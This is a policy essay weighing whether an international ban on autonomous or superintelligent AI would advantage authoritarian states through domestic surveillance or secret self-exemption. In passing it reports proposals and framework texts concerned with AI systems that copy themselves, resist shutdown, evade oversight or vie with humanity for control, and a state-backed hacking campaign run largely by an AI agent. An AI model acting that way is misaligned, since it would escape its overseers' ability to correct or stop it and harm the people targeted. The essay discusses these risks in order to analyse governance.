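# Would a Global Ban on Autonomous AI Favour Authoritarian States?

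## What a ban on autonomous AI would ask governments to police

A global ban on autonomous AI would be an international agreement in which governments stop people from building, and in some versions from running, artificial intelligence that acts without close human direction. No such agreement exists, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several since 2024, mostly because they fear that humans would lose control of systems much more capable than themselves. Every draft depends on each government to enforce the ban on its own citizens and companies. Critics worry that states that already censor the internet and watch their populations might do this more easily than democracies, so that a ban would strengthen them or lend respectability to their methods. How serious this danger is depends a good deal on what governments would have to police, and the proposals differ widely on that.

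### Autonomous AI and tool AI

Autonomous AI pursues goals over many steps with little human direction. For example, a system told to find customers for a product might search the web, write emails, read the replies and change its plan without further instructions. Tool AI, which would stay legal under the ban, answers questions or performs bounded tasks under human direction. Examples include a translation program and a chatbot that drafts a letter for someone to check and send.

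The border between tools and autonomous agents is blurry. The fullest attempt to draw it is *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He describes a spectrum from passive tools, which provide information and leave the user to act, to agents that act with less and less oversight. He locates the danger in systems that combine high autonomy with generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them). He would therefore allow self-driving cars, which are autonomous but do only one job, and good chatbots, which are broad and competent but wait for a user's instructions. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he also counts some agents as tools, provided that humans keep the important decisions and developers can quantify the chance that the system will exceed its limits,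 much as engineers publish a mean time between failures.

Autonomy often lies outside the model, which complicates enforcement. Developers surround a neural network with what Aguirre calls scaffolding, ordinary software that connects the model's outputs to new inputs, and they give it tools such as web search or the ability to execute programs. A hobbyist can add such software to the same model that answers homework questions and leave it running. A law against autonomy itself would therefore have to cover what people do with models on their own machines, while a law against training very powerful models would not, at least at first.

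### What the proposals would prohibit

Most of the well-known proposals target superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work, or the large training runs that might produce it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, now signed by more than 71,000 people, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and strong public support for it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon among the signatories when the statement came out in October 2025. The campaign group ControlAI wants to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, and its plan, *A Narrow Path*, would also bar AI systems from improving other AI systems. The most detailed text comes from the Machine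 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (single additions or multiplications), require approval for runs down to a hundredth of that size, and restrict research into better training methods. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about four times the proposed limit to train. People could still use existing models, and MIRI expects narrow AI for biology and medicine to remain legal, according to the *Summary* (2026) of its governance research.

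Two proposals address autonomy more directly. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes a cap on computation a thousand times higher than MIRI's training limit and relies on liability for much of what falls below it. Anyone who builds or operates a system that is at once highly autonomous, general and capable would be liable for the harm it causes, even without proof of negligence. Developers could escape this liability, which is more a deterrent than a ban, by showing that their system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. The second proposal, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which Hardin (2026) announced in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, comes from a coalition of faith groups, labour unions and conservative and progressive organisations. The coalition rejects designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown, and wants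 independent oversight of highly autonomous systems.

Almost nobody has drafted a literal ban on autonomous AI, one that would cover every agent anybody runs. Anyone who objects to "the ban" because of the surveillance it would need should specify which ban they mean.

### From treaty to police work

A treaty binds states rather than companies or individuals, so the governments that join have to pass laws at home and enforce them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Article I would bar each government from developing superintelligence and require it to "prohibit and prevent" such development within its borders. The article on training would likewise bar governments from conducting training runs above the ceiling or permitting anyone under their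 jurisdiction to do so. Each government would have 120 days to find the larger groups of AI chips in its territory and move them to declared sites, and a new international agency would inspect the results. Under Aguirre's similar scheme, an international agency would settle limits on computation with the member states, and the limits would "then take legal force in the signatory countries".

How far those national laws intrude on ordinary life depends on what they cover. In rough order, from least intrusive to most, governments might police:

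1. Chip factories and data centres. These are large, expensive and few. MIRI's draft would put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (a standard AI processor; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025) under monitoring. Police and intelligence agencies would look for hidden ones through supply records, electricity use and whistleblowers.
2. Companies. Under the treaty draft on the book's website, a developer planning a medium-sized training run would have to report it beforehand, submit the code and let inspectors see the data. Aguirre expects that only a handful of large firms would need to cooperate, and he argues that his limits would not require intrusive surveillance.
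3. Research. Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. The MIRI team lists the tracking of researchers among the parts of its own plan that a government could abuse.
4. Published model weights. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer has published, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Users can usually strip out its safety measures, which is why Aguirre wants strong limits on future releases, comparable to the secrecy around nuclear and explosives technology. Such limits fall on developers. Recalling a model that people have already downloaded would mean searching private disks.
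5. Agents that individuals run. To find these, a government would need to know which programs are running on home computers and rented servers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and consider it morally undesirable in any case.

Governments can find a building that draws as much power as a town without reading private messages, so the worry about surveillance states has much less force at the top of this list than at the bottom. But a ban may extend further down it over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² within five years, and their draft requires no approval for runs of that size. They therefore propose restricting research, which they admit is controversial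 and normally a bad idea, because they would rather monitor some thousands of specialists than everyone's laptop. They also concede that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, governments would have to control use as well as training, which would take more invasive measures. Their draft dates from November 2025, and each further year of progress before a ban makes that situation more likely.

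### Domestic enforcement and state compliance

People arguing about authoritarian states often confuse the two duties in Article I. Domestic enforcement means that a government makes the people and firms under its rule obey the ban, which takes capacity, such as inspectors, records, courts and police. State compliance means that a government obeys the ban in its own laboratories, armed forces and agencies. This requires willingness, or else fear that other members will discover a violation, so it depends on verification, the means by which treaty members check on one another.

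The Soviet Union was good at preventing its citizens from breaking a weapons ban and very bad at complying with one itself. It was among the original members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty against germ weapons that came into force in 1975. No Soviet citizen had any realistic chance of setting up a private germ-weapons laboratory, but the government ran an enormous secret programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, as president of Russia. The government's control over its citizens helped to keep the programme secret, and foreign officials who judged its reliability by that control would have been badly wrong.

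Self-exemption is when a government enforces a ban on its population while secretly breaking it. This differs from an enforcement advantage, which is the ability to enforce a ban domestically with fewer violations or fewer resources than another state. A country with a large enforcement advantage that also kept its own promises would be an excellent treaty partner for the safety of other countries. Its rivals might still resent how easily it complied, and its own citizens might have much to fear from its methods.

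### Which states count as authoritarian

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg sorts countries into four classes: liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies. "Authoritarian" here means both kinds of autocracy. In a closed autocracy, such as China, North Korea or Saudi Arabia, citizens cannot choose their rulers in multiparty elections. An electoral autocracy, such as Russia, holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair. V-Dem has classed India as an electoral autocracy in recent years, a judgment the Indian government rejects.

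The label "authoritarian" describes how rulers gain and keep power, but it is a poor guide to what they can get done. China has a large internet regulator and already makes AI providers register with it. Libya, which V-Dem also counts as an autocracy, has had rival governments in the east and the west for most of the past decade, and neither could inventory the computers in the whole country. Much of the argument about bans and authoritarian states is about China, and its conclusions may not apply to Russia and are of almost no use for judging Libya.

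### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Scher and colleagues treat the United States and China as essential to any ban. The two governments are talking, but about more modest measures. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to open talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. In July the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI development, published a private proposal to slow down, which neither government has adopted. Thomas Larsen, one of its six authors, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim was to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one.

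Official US-China talks on AI began in September, as part of the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) carries the Chinese commerce ministry's description of the first session. During Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the two sides agreed on another round in November and on a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House also announced that the leaders would use the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence in general, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This invites confusion, because the *Statement on Superintelligence* concerns systems that nobody is known to have built, while a US-China dialogue on "superintelligence" would cover AI of every sort.

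The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out the scope of the talks on 10 November. He expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, according to the same article, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). For now, the autocracy is the one asking for coordination, but this is weak evidence of how China would behave under a ban, because the request commits Beijing to very little while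 there is no treaty text on the table.

The Shenzhen meeting did not settle the dispute over AI chips and export controls, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The most concrete later news came on 20 November, when Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of the measures announced so far limits what either country may build. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

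## The case that a ban favours surveillance states

In the first years of a ban, governments would mostly be watching data centres and a few companies, and a democracy can do that about as well as an autocracy. The argument that a ban favours surveillance states is about the later years. In its strongest form it goes roughly like this:

1. A ban that lasts will eventually have to stop individuals and small groups, because the cost of building dangerous AI keeps falling.
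2. To stop them, a government has to monitor networks, devices and people.
3. Some authoritarian governments already do this. China, for example, makes people register phone numbers and online accounts under their real names, filters internet traffic at its borders and uses informants. Its courts answer to the Communist Party and rarely obstruct the police.
4. Enforcing the ban would therefore cost these governments little extra, while democracies would have to build new machinery and give up liberties that their citizens value.

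The conclusion concerns domestic enforcement only, not state compliance.

### Why a lasting ban would reach small groups

Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch, made the most detailed case for the first premise in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He considered a pause that has no fixed end date and holds back advanced AI for more than ten years. He inferred from an estimate of the human brain's computation that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, the same ceiling that MIRI later proposed for training runs. A run of that size cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so if the trend has held, the same run would cost less than $500,000 today.

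Barnett argues that even if governments made chips scarcer through an international ban that raised hardware production costs by 1,000%, ordinary technical progress might cancel the increase within a decade. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed. He cites an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that the computation required for a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. Much algorithmic progress comes from small experiments and published ideas, so a government that wanted to stop it would have to police what researchers tell one another.

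These trends come from decades when companies invested heavily in computing. Under a ban, investors would leave the field and many researchers would find other work, so costs would probably fall more slowly, perhaps much more slowly. Still, an essay in the magazine Persuasion that calls for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence warns that within a few years, the resources needed to build it could become too small for anyone to monitor, and gives this as a reason to act quickly.

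Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) gives the most useful example for the second premise. Belrose, a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, expected illegal laboratories to form in countries that had paused AI and to rent hardware in countries that had not. The police would find no warehouse full of chips or unusual electricity bill on their own territory, so they would have to look at network traffic, payments or the people involved. Belrose was describing a pause that only some countries join, but a worldwide ban would have the same problem if even one member with large data centres enforced it badly. The main reply is that governments can police chips and the firms that own them instead of citizens.

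### What it takes to deter a violator

Suppose that someone gains *b* by breaking the ban, that the authorities catch and punish violators with probability *p*, and that the punishment costs a violator *F*. On average, breaking the ban then brings *b* − *pF*. Someone who weighs costs and benefits this way will obey when

*pF* > *b*.

This is a simplified version of the economic model of crime that Gary Becker developed in the 1960s. Let *b* = 1. If *F* = 5, the authorities have to catch more than 20% of violators, because 1/5 = 0.2. If *F* = 20, they have to catch more than 5%. The table gives the expected penalty, *pF*, for two levels of monitoring and two levels of punishment. The ban deters wherever *pF* is above 1.

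| | Milder penalty (*F* = 5) | Harsher penalty (*F* = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Police catch 10% of violators | 0.5 | 2 |
| Police catch 30% of violators | 1.5 | 6 |

Harsh penalties and wide monitoring are therefore separate sources of advantage. A government that catches few violators can compensate by punishing them severely, which requires no cameras or internet filters. Democracies can do this too, as American federal courts do when they impose sentences of several decades for drug offences. Criminologists have mostly found that people respond more to the risk of arrest than to the length of the sentence, so the right-hand column probably overstates the advantage of harsh governments.

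Compliant courts strengthen deterrence by raising *p*. If the police find 25% of violators and independent judges convict 60% of those, *p* is 15% and the milder penalty does not deter violations. If obedient judges convict 95%, *p* is about 24% and the same penalty does. But judges who convict nearly everyone also convict the innocent. If a law-abiding person faces a probability *q* of the same punishment, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* > *b*, because obeying the law no longer guarantees safety from punishment. With *p* at 24% and *q* at 10%, the milder penalty again fails to deter. Compliant courts are therefore an advantage only if the police mostly arrest the right people.

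The gain from a violation may also grow. Barnett expects AI to make whoever develops it immensely wealthy, and points out that enforcement would have to outweigh this temptation. If the gain, *b*, rises to 10, a penalty of 20 deters people only when the police catch more than half of violators, and a penalty of 5 deters nobody even if the police catch everyone. A government then has to stop people before they act, which takes much more surveillance than punishing some of them afterwards.

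### When universal surveillance would be necessary

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes when such prevention would be needed. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a crime, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but considers it unreasonable to be confident that it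 is false.

The need for surveillance depends on the kind of danger. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with apocalyptic motives could cause it. Deterrence fails because even if only one person in a million is undeterrable, there are about 8,000 such people worldwide. He concludes that "ubiquitous real-time surveillance" may be necessary specifically for Type-1 vulnerabilities.

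Bostrom is more doubtful about the other cases. In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each do slight damage, as with greenhouse gas emissions. Governments can usually penalise polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape, so they need no special surveillance unless the harmful acts are very hard to observe. In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to do something devastating. He doubts that watching citizens would help much here, and thinks stronger domestic control could just as easily make conflict between states worse.

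Bostrom names AI in passing as a possible source of Type-2a dangers. That fits the present fairly well, because only a handful of companies and governments have the means to attempt superintelligence. A ban now would need inspectors and agreements between states much more than surveillance of the public. AI would start to resemble a Type-1 danger if people could build such systems at home. But Bostrom's bomb-makers want destruction, whereas a hobbyist who builds a dangerous AI may only want money or admiration and may believe the system is safe. Far more people have such motives, but the threat of prison would deter most of them. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a single violation could do, since a law that deters 99% of 10,000 tempted people still leaves 100.

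For Type-1 dangers, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and human officers review anything suspicious. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of global output. AI that only classifies footage would presumably count as tool AI, so a ban on autonomous AI would leave this use legal.

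Bostrom does not compare democracies with autocracies, but two of his points can be used to argue that a ban favours autocracies. First, a system like the Panopticon would take many years to build and the danger might come with little warning, so governments would need the capacity in advance. A state that already watches its population closely has a head start. Second, he writes that under a Type-1 threat, a state that refused such controls because its constitution protects privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community", comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates. This would put liberal democracies in breach of the rules.

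He did not recommend building any of this. He concluded that the hypothesis gives a reason to favour stronger surveillance, but that other considerations might outweigh it, including the help that surveillance would give despots against rebellions. In 2019 he told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" (*Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*).

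### Global tyranny is a different worry

Barnett applied Bostrom's scenario to AI. Without something like a world government, he argued, any country could break the agreement and become enormously rich, much as tax havens undercut other countries but with far more to gain. He concluded that "constructing a global police state" was plausibly the only way to sustain a pause for more than a few decades, though he called this uncertain. He also feared the damage would outlast the pause, noting that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans long after reunification. He would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but did not think the evidence in 2023 came close to showing this. Belrose doubted that governments would ever agree on a global pause. If they did, she expected enforcing it to create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny, and she referred readers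 to Barnett for the full argument.

The investor Peter Thiel has since put this worry in religious terms. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he counted Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the "legionnaires of the Antichrist", who want a world government to stop science, as Reason (2025) reported. In a 2026 essay, he and Sam Wolfe present treaties and coordinated AI moratoriums as the institutions through which a future world ruler would govern. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet at his 'Antichrist' theory* that this villain closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. These include Palantir, which sells data-analysis and surveillance software to governments. Thiel's interests do not make him wrong, but he adds little to Barnett's account of why enforcement would have to be so intrusive.

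These writers fear that a ban would put everyone under the same kind of rule, shrinking the difference between surveillance states and the rest. None of them argues that it would favour China over the United States. Their arguments imply an advantage for existing autocracies only if democracies would refuse to build the surveillance apparatus, or build it late, and so enforce the ban badly. This seems plausible. Scott Alexander (2023) wrote in *Pause For Thought*, an overview of the pause debate, that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, so a poorly enforced pause mainly hurts them. A democracy that passed the ban without enforcing it might be left with its least careful developers.

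### Can a censor detect AI work?

The third premise is that some governments already have surveillance systems, but built them to watch speech and identity. Chinese police use facial recognition and movement tracking to follow protests, according to Just Security. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 13* describes an unsecured Chinese police database that combined facial recognition with personal data to monitor foreigners. Officers can use systems like these to identify a person, trace their movements and search what they have written. But someone who adapts a model on a home computer need not post anything or go anywhere, and the computer may use no more electricity than it would running a video game.

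Some of the tools surveillance states already use would help them enforce a ban. Real-name registration can link a rented server to a customer. A national firewall can block foreign sites that distribute models and interrupt connections to foreign data centres, which would make Belrose's illegal laboratories much harder to run from China than from France. Censors can delete instructions and offers of banned software. Informants are useful against almost any crime that involves more than one person.

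These tools work poorly against someone who already has the hardware and has already downloaded the model. The Human Rights Foundation welcomes open-weight models because dissidents can run them without exposing their activity to the state or to companies it controls. This is an advocate's judgment rather than a test of what the police can find, but the technical point is sound. A government would need software on the person's computer to see what they were doing. China tried something similar in 2009, when it ordered manufacturers to supply a filtering program called Green Dam with every new PC. It dropped the requirement for home computers after objections from users, companies and foreign governments.

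Even good detection software would raise many false alarms, because games, video editing and scientific work use the same processors as AI. Suppose a country has 100 million suitable computers, and 1,000 of their owners are breaking the ban. Software that flags 99% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 990 violators and about a million innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct. No independent judge should issue a search warrant on that basis, but a police state could search a million homes if it thought the matter important enough. This gives authoritarian states a real advantage, which comes from their freedom to search innocent people rather than from better sensors.

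### Equipment and legal limits

Democracies also have a good deal of surveillance equipment. Steven Feldstein (2022), in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, searched public sources for four kinds of AI-powered system: facial recognition, sensor networks in "smart cities", data-driven policing and automated monitoring of social media. He found at least one of them in 97 countries, 52 of which V-Dem classed as democracies. V-Dem counted 89 democracies and 90 autocracies for the year he used, so 58% of democracies and 50% of autocracies had at least one of these systems.

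The index records only whether a country has these tools, so a government with cameras in one city counts the same as China, which has combined biometric and online monitoring to control a whole region, Xinjiang. The equipment has also performed poorly in many places. Lahore in Pakistan installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, and over the next several years total crime in the surrounding province stayed flat or rose. People Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines described their government's Chinese-made systems as largely "security theater". Some autocracies also lack easy access to the best technology. According to The Insider, sanctions force Russia and North Korea to import chips for AI surveillance through semi-legal channels at higher prices.

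The larger difference is in what the law lets officials do with the equipment. In 1978, after the authorities had used electronic surveillance against civil rights activists and protesters, the US Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which set conditions for some kinds of monitoring. Portland, Oregon, has banned facial recognition altogether. The European Union's AI Act bars police from using live facial recognition in public places except for listed purposes, and even then they normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. The legislators who wrote these rules deliberately lowered *p*, preferring to let some offenders escape.

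A legislature can also repeal such rules faster than a country can build a surveillance system. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If an AI disaster frightened voters as badly, the rich democracies could probably close much of the enforcement gap within a few years by reducing their citizens' privacy. Americans are already arguing over the limits. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War clashed over restrictions on the use of the company's AI, in a dispute that involved both mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Mounk discusses it with a former White House adviser in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*.

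Weak democracies and partly free states may have more to lose than either China or the established democracies. Feldstein identified 67 of these "swing states", including India, Kenya and the Philippines, and found that 44 already had AI surveillance. He had earlier found that governments that curtailed political liberties were much more likely to abuse surveillance technology. These governments already own some of the equipment and face weaker courts than liberal democracies do, so a treaty that required close monitoring of citizens could give them a respectable reason to expand surveillance.

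## The case that authoritarian governments would exempt themselves

A ban could also favour authoritarian states if they secretly exempted themselves from it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) give the bluntest recent statement of this worry in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that China wants international limits on AI because it expects Americans to obey them and does not intend to obey them itself. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank that has long been sceptical of arms control, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies.

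### Dodge and Hochberg's argument

Dodge and Hochberg argue that in the United States and allied countries, the rule of law generally backs a treaty once the government has accepted it, so people will obey the rules "more or less". In China, they say, the ruling party decides whether anyone obeys. They believe Chinese leaders understand this difference and plan to exploit it by signing a treaty that would restrain American laboratories and making sure Chinese ones ignored it. They say China has treated trade agreements the same way, and compare this with German and Soviet conduct under earlier arms treaties.

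Critics of a ban also argue that a slowdown helps whoever is behind. China trails in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if others slow down while it tries to speed up. This argument mostly depends on China exempting itself from the ban. If the United States and China both stopped, the American lead would stay roughly the same. The main exception is a ban that caps capabilities at about the American level, because China could then catch up without breaking any rule.

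A government that broke the ban would also gain an advantage in knowledge. Dodge and Hochberg note that a country that complies with an arms treaty stops learning about the banned weapons, while a violator keeps learning. American researchers who had stopped building autonomous systems might become worse at defending against them. Dodge and Hochberg put the likelihood that any treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero".

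The premise about American courts is too simple, because democracies can exempt themselves too, though they find it harder to do so secretly. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty can bind the United States internationally even if judges cannot apply it until Congress passes a law. The executive can also break such a law in secret. From 2001 the National Security Agency intercepted some Americans' international communications without the warrants that the 1978 surveillance act normally required. The New York Times exposed the programme four years later, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request, and Congress then legalised much of it.

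Dodge and Hochberg infer China's intentions from its past behaviour and have no direct evidence of what the leadership plans. One of their examples involves autonomous AI. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, to spy on about thirty organisations. The agent did 80 to 90% of the work, and about four of the intrusions succeeded. In July of that year, China's premier had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. No treaty forbade the operation, and American agencies also hack foreign targets, so the case is weak evidence of how China would treat a ban, though it shows how much a security service would give up by obeying one.

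### Could anyone check?

China's intentions would matter less if other countries could see it cheating. Dodge and Hochberg think this is impossible. Arms inspectors can count missiles and compare the total with a limit. An AI model, however, can write a legal brief in the morning, draft a phishing campaign at noon and help to design a protein in the evening, and an inspector would find the same inventory all day. What countries compete over, they argue, is processor time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and inspections or ceilings would not work for any of these. (By their own account, Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section that contains this argument, after a conversation with one of them.)

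The example is convincing about using a model but much less so about training one, which takes large numbers of chips that inspectors could look for. Scher and colleagues also assume that the parties do not trust each other, so they make verification central to their draft treaty.

Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also requires tracking hardware. They want the United States to deny China and its allies chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise, and cite estimates that control over such inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. Officials who can keep chips out of China can presumably estimate roughly how many are there. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that export controls mainly require a government to supervise its own sellers, whereas verification requires access to Chinese sites. The distinction is fair, but they also describe how badly the controls leak. In 2025, for example,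 Singapore charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

### How control at home helps a government to cheat

Suppose a government wants to run a secret laboratory in breach of the ban. Everyone who understands what the laboratory is for might expose it. If *n* people know, and each has a probability *r* of exposing it in any given year, the chance that the secret survives for *t* years is

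(1 − *r*)ⁿᵗ,

assuming that people act independently. Take 1,000 people and, purely for illustration, a risk of 0.1% per person per year. The secret has a 37% chance of lasting one year and a 5% chance of lasting three. If the risk per person falls to 0.01%, the chance of lasting three years rises to 74%.

Authoritarian governments have several ways of lowering *r*. Chinese censors would stop domestic newspapers from printing an insider's story, so the insider would have to reach a foreign journalist or intelligence service, and China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023. Chinese courts answer to the party, so a whistleblower could not expect their protection. Spending is also easier to hide in China. The United States has secret budgets too, but congressional committees that include opposition members can examine them, and China has no opposition to do this.

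Any government can lower *n* by not telling most of the staff what they are working on. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know its purpose. The American public learned of it only after Hiroshima, though Soviet spies had known for years. A democracy can therefore keep a very large project secret, at least in wartime, and a rival's spies may matter more for verification than a free press.

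The ban could help a government equip a secret laboratory. Once the government had tracked down the country's chips and leading researchers, as MIRI's draft requires, and closed the private laboratories, it would have idle chips and a list of researchers who needed work. It could leave some of the chips off its declaration and send them, with some of the researchers, to a military institute. Chinese companies could not refuse, whereas American companies could sue, and their former engineers could talk to reporters or to Congress.

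A state can therefore have an enforcement advantage and also exempt itself from the ban. The two can even support each other, since the surveillance that finds a hobbyist's rented server can also find an engineer who writes to a foreign newspaper. But they need separate remedies. Democracies could answer an enforcement advantage by improving their own policing, while better policing in France or the United States would not expose a secret laboratory in China. To find one, other members would need to examine Chinese state facilities using inspectors, satellites and spies.

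A government that tightly controls its country has nobody else to blame if it is caught cheating on the ban. If foreign intelligence found an undeclared data centre in Libya, the authorities there might not have known about it, but Beijing could hardly claim ignorance of one in China.

### Chinese statements about human control

One reply to Dodge and Hochberg is that Chinese leaders seem to fear uncontrolled AI themselves. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements that suggest this. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humans must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against reckless competition between countries. In July 2026, Xi Jinping himself called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and to keep AI "always under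 human control" in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

MIRI quotes Xi accurately but selectively. In the full speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he talks much more about development than about danger. His first recommendation is to encourage open source and put AI to wider use, which would be harder under a ban that restricted open-weight models. Right after the passage on human control, he urges countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint Chinese officials often make about American export controls. MIRI leaves out both points. The official summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), includes the line about human control but omits the one about losing it.

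Specialists disagree about how significant the speech is. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She adds that "control" in Chinese policy may also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a real change in posture but notes that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

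A technical document, version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, gives somewhat better evidence. A standards committee under the country's internet regulator published it in September 2025. It warns that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and end up "vying with humanity for control", as Jiang (2025) reported in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* for the state-run China Daily. It also recommends leaving the final decision to humans and having circuit breakers for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, conclude that the framework mainly addresses Chinese officials and developers, which makes it more credible than a speech to foreigners. But it is not binding, and they judged that China still gave development more weight than risk.

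Even if all these statements are sincere, they don't answer Dodge and Hochberg's main charge, because a government can want to keep AI under control without being willing to let other countries limit it. Sheehan and Singer describe a party that fears AI might escape human control, including the party's own. A government with that fear has good reason to shut down private laboratories, but it may regard a state laboratory under military discipline as the safest place to continue the work. The government statements in MIRI's collection contain no agreement to cap how capable Chinese AI may become or to allow foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

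Leaders might also feel entitled to cheat if they saw the treaty as an American ploy. According to a column in Jewish World Review, Chinese officials already take AI risks seriously, and the hard part is persuading them that safety is not a pretext for holding China back. Trump and Xi's November promise about military AI does at least concern what states themselves do, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it will work.

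### Who gains from an AI that nobody controls?

A government that cares nothing for treaties might still obey the ban out of self-interest. Shlomit Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that neither Washington nor Beijing benefits from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, speed up the development of their successors or evade oversight. Wagman, now at the Harvard Kennedy School, used to run Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing.

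This is a good argument if leaders believe the danger is large. Suppose they value obeying the ban at 0, building a superintelligence they control at 1, and losing control of it at −10. Breaking the ban looks worthwhile whenever they put the chance of losing control below 1 in 11, or about 9%. They would probably get their estimate from the engineers who wanted to build the system. And if they suspected a rival was cheating, obeying would be worth less than 0, because they might suffer the catastrophe anyway or lose the race.

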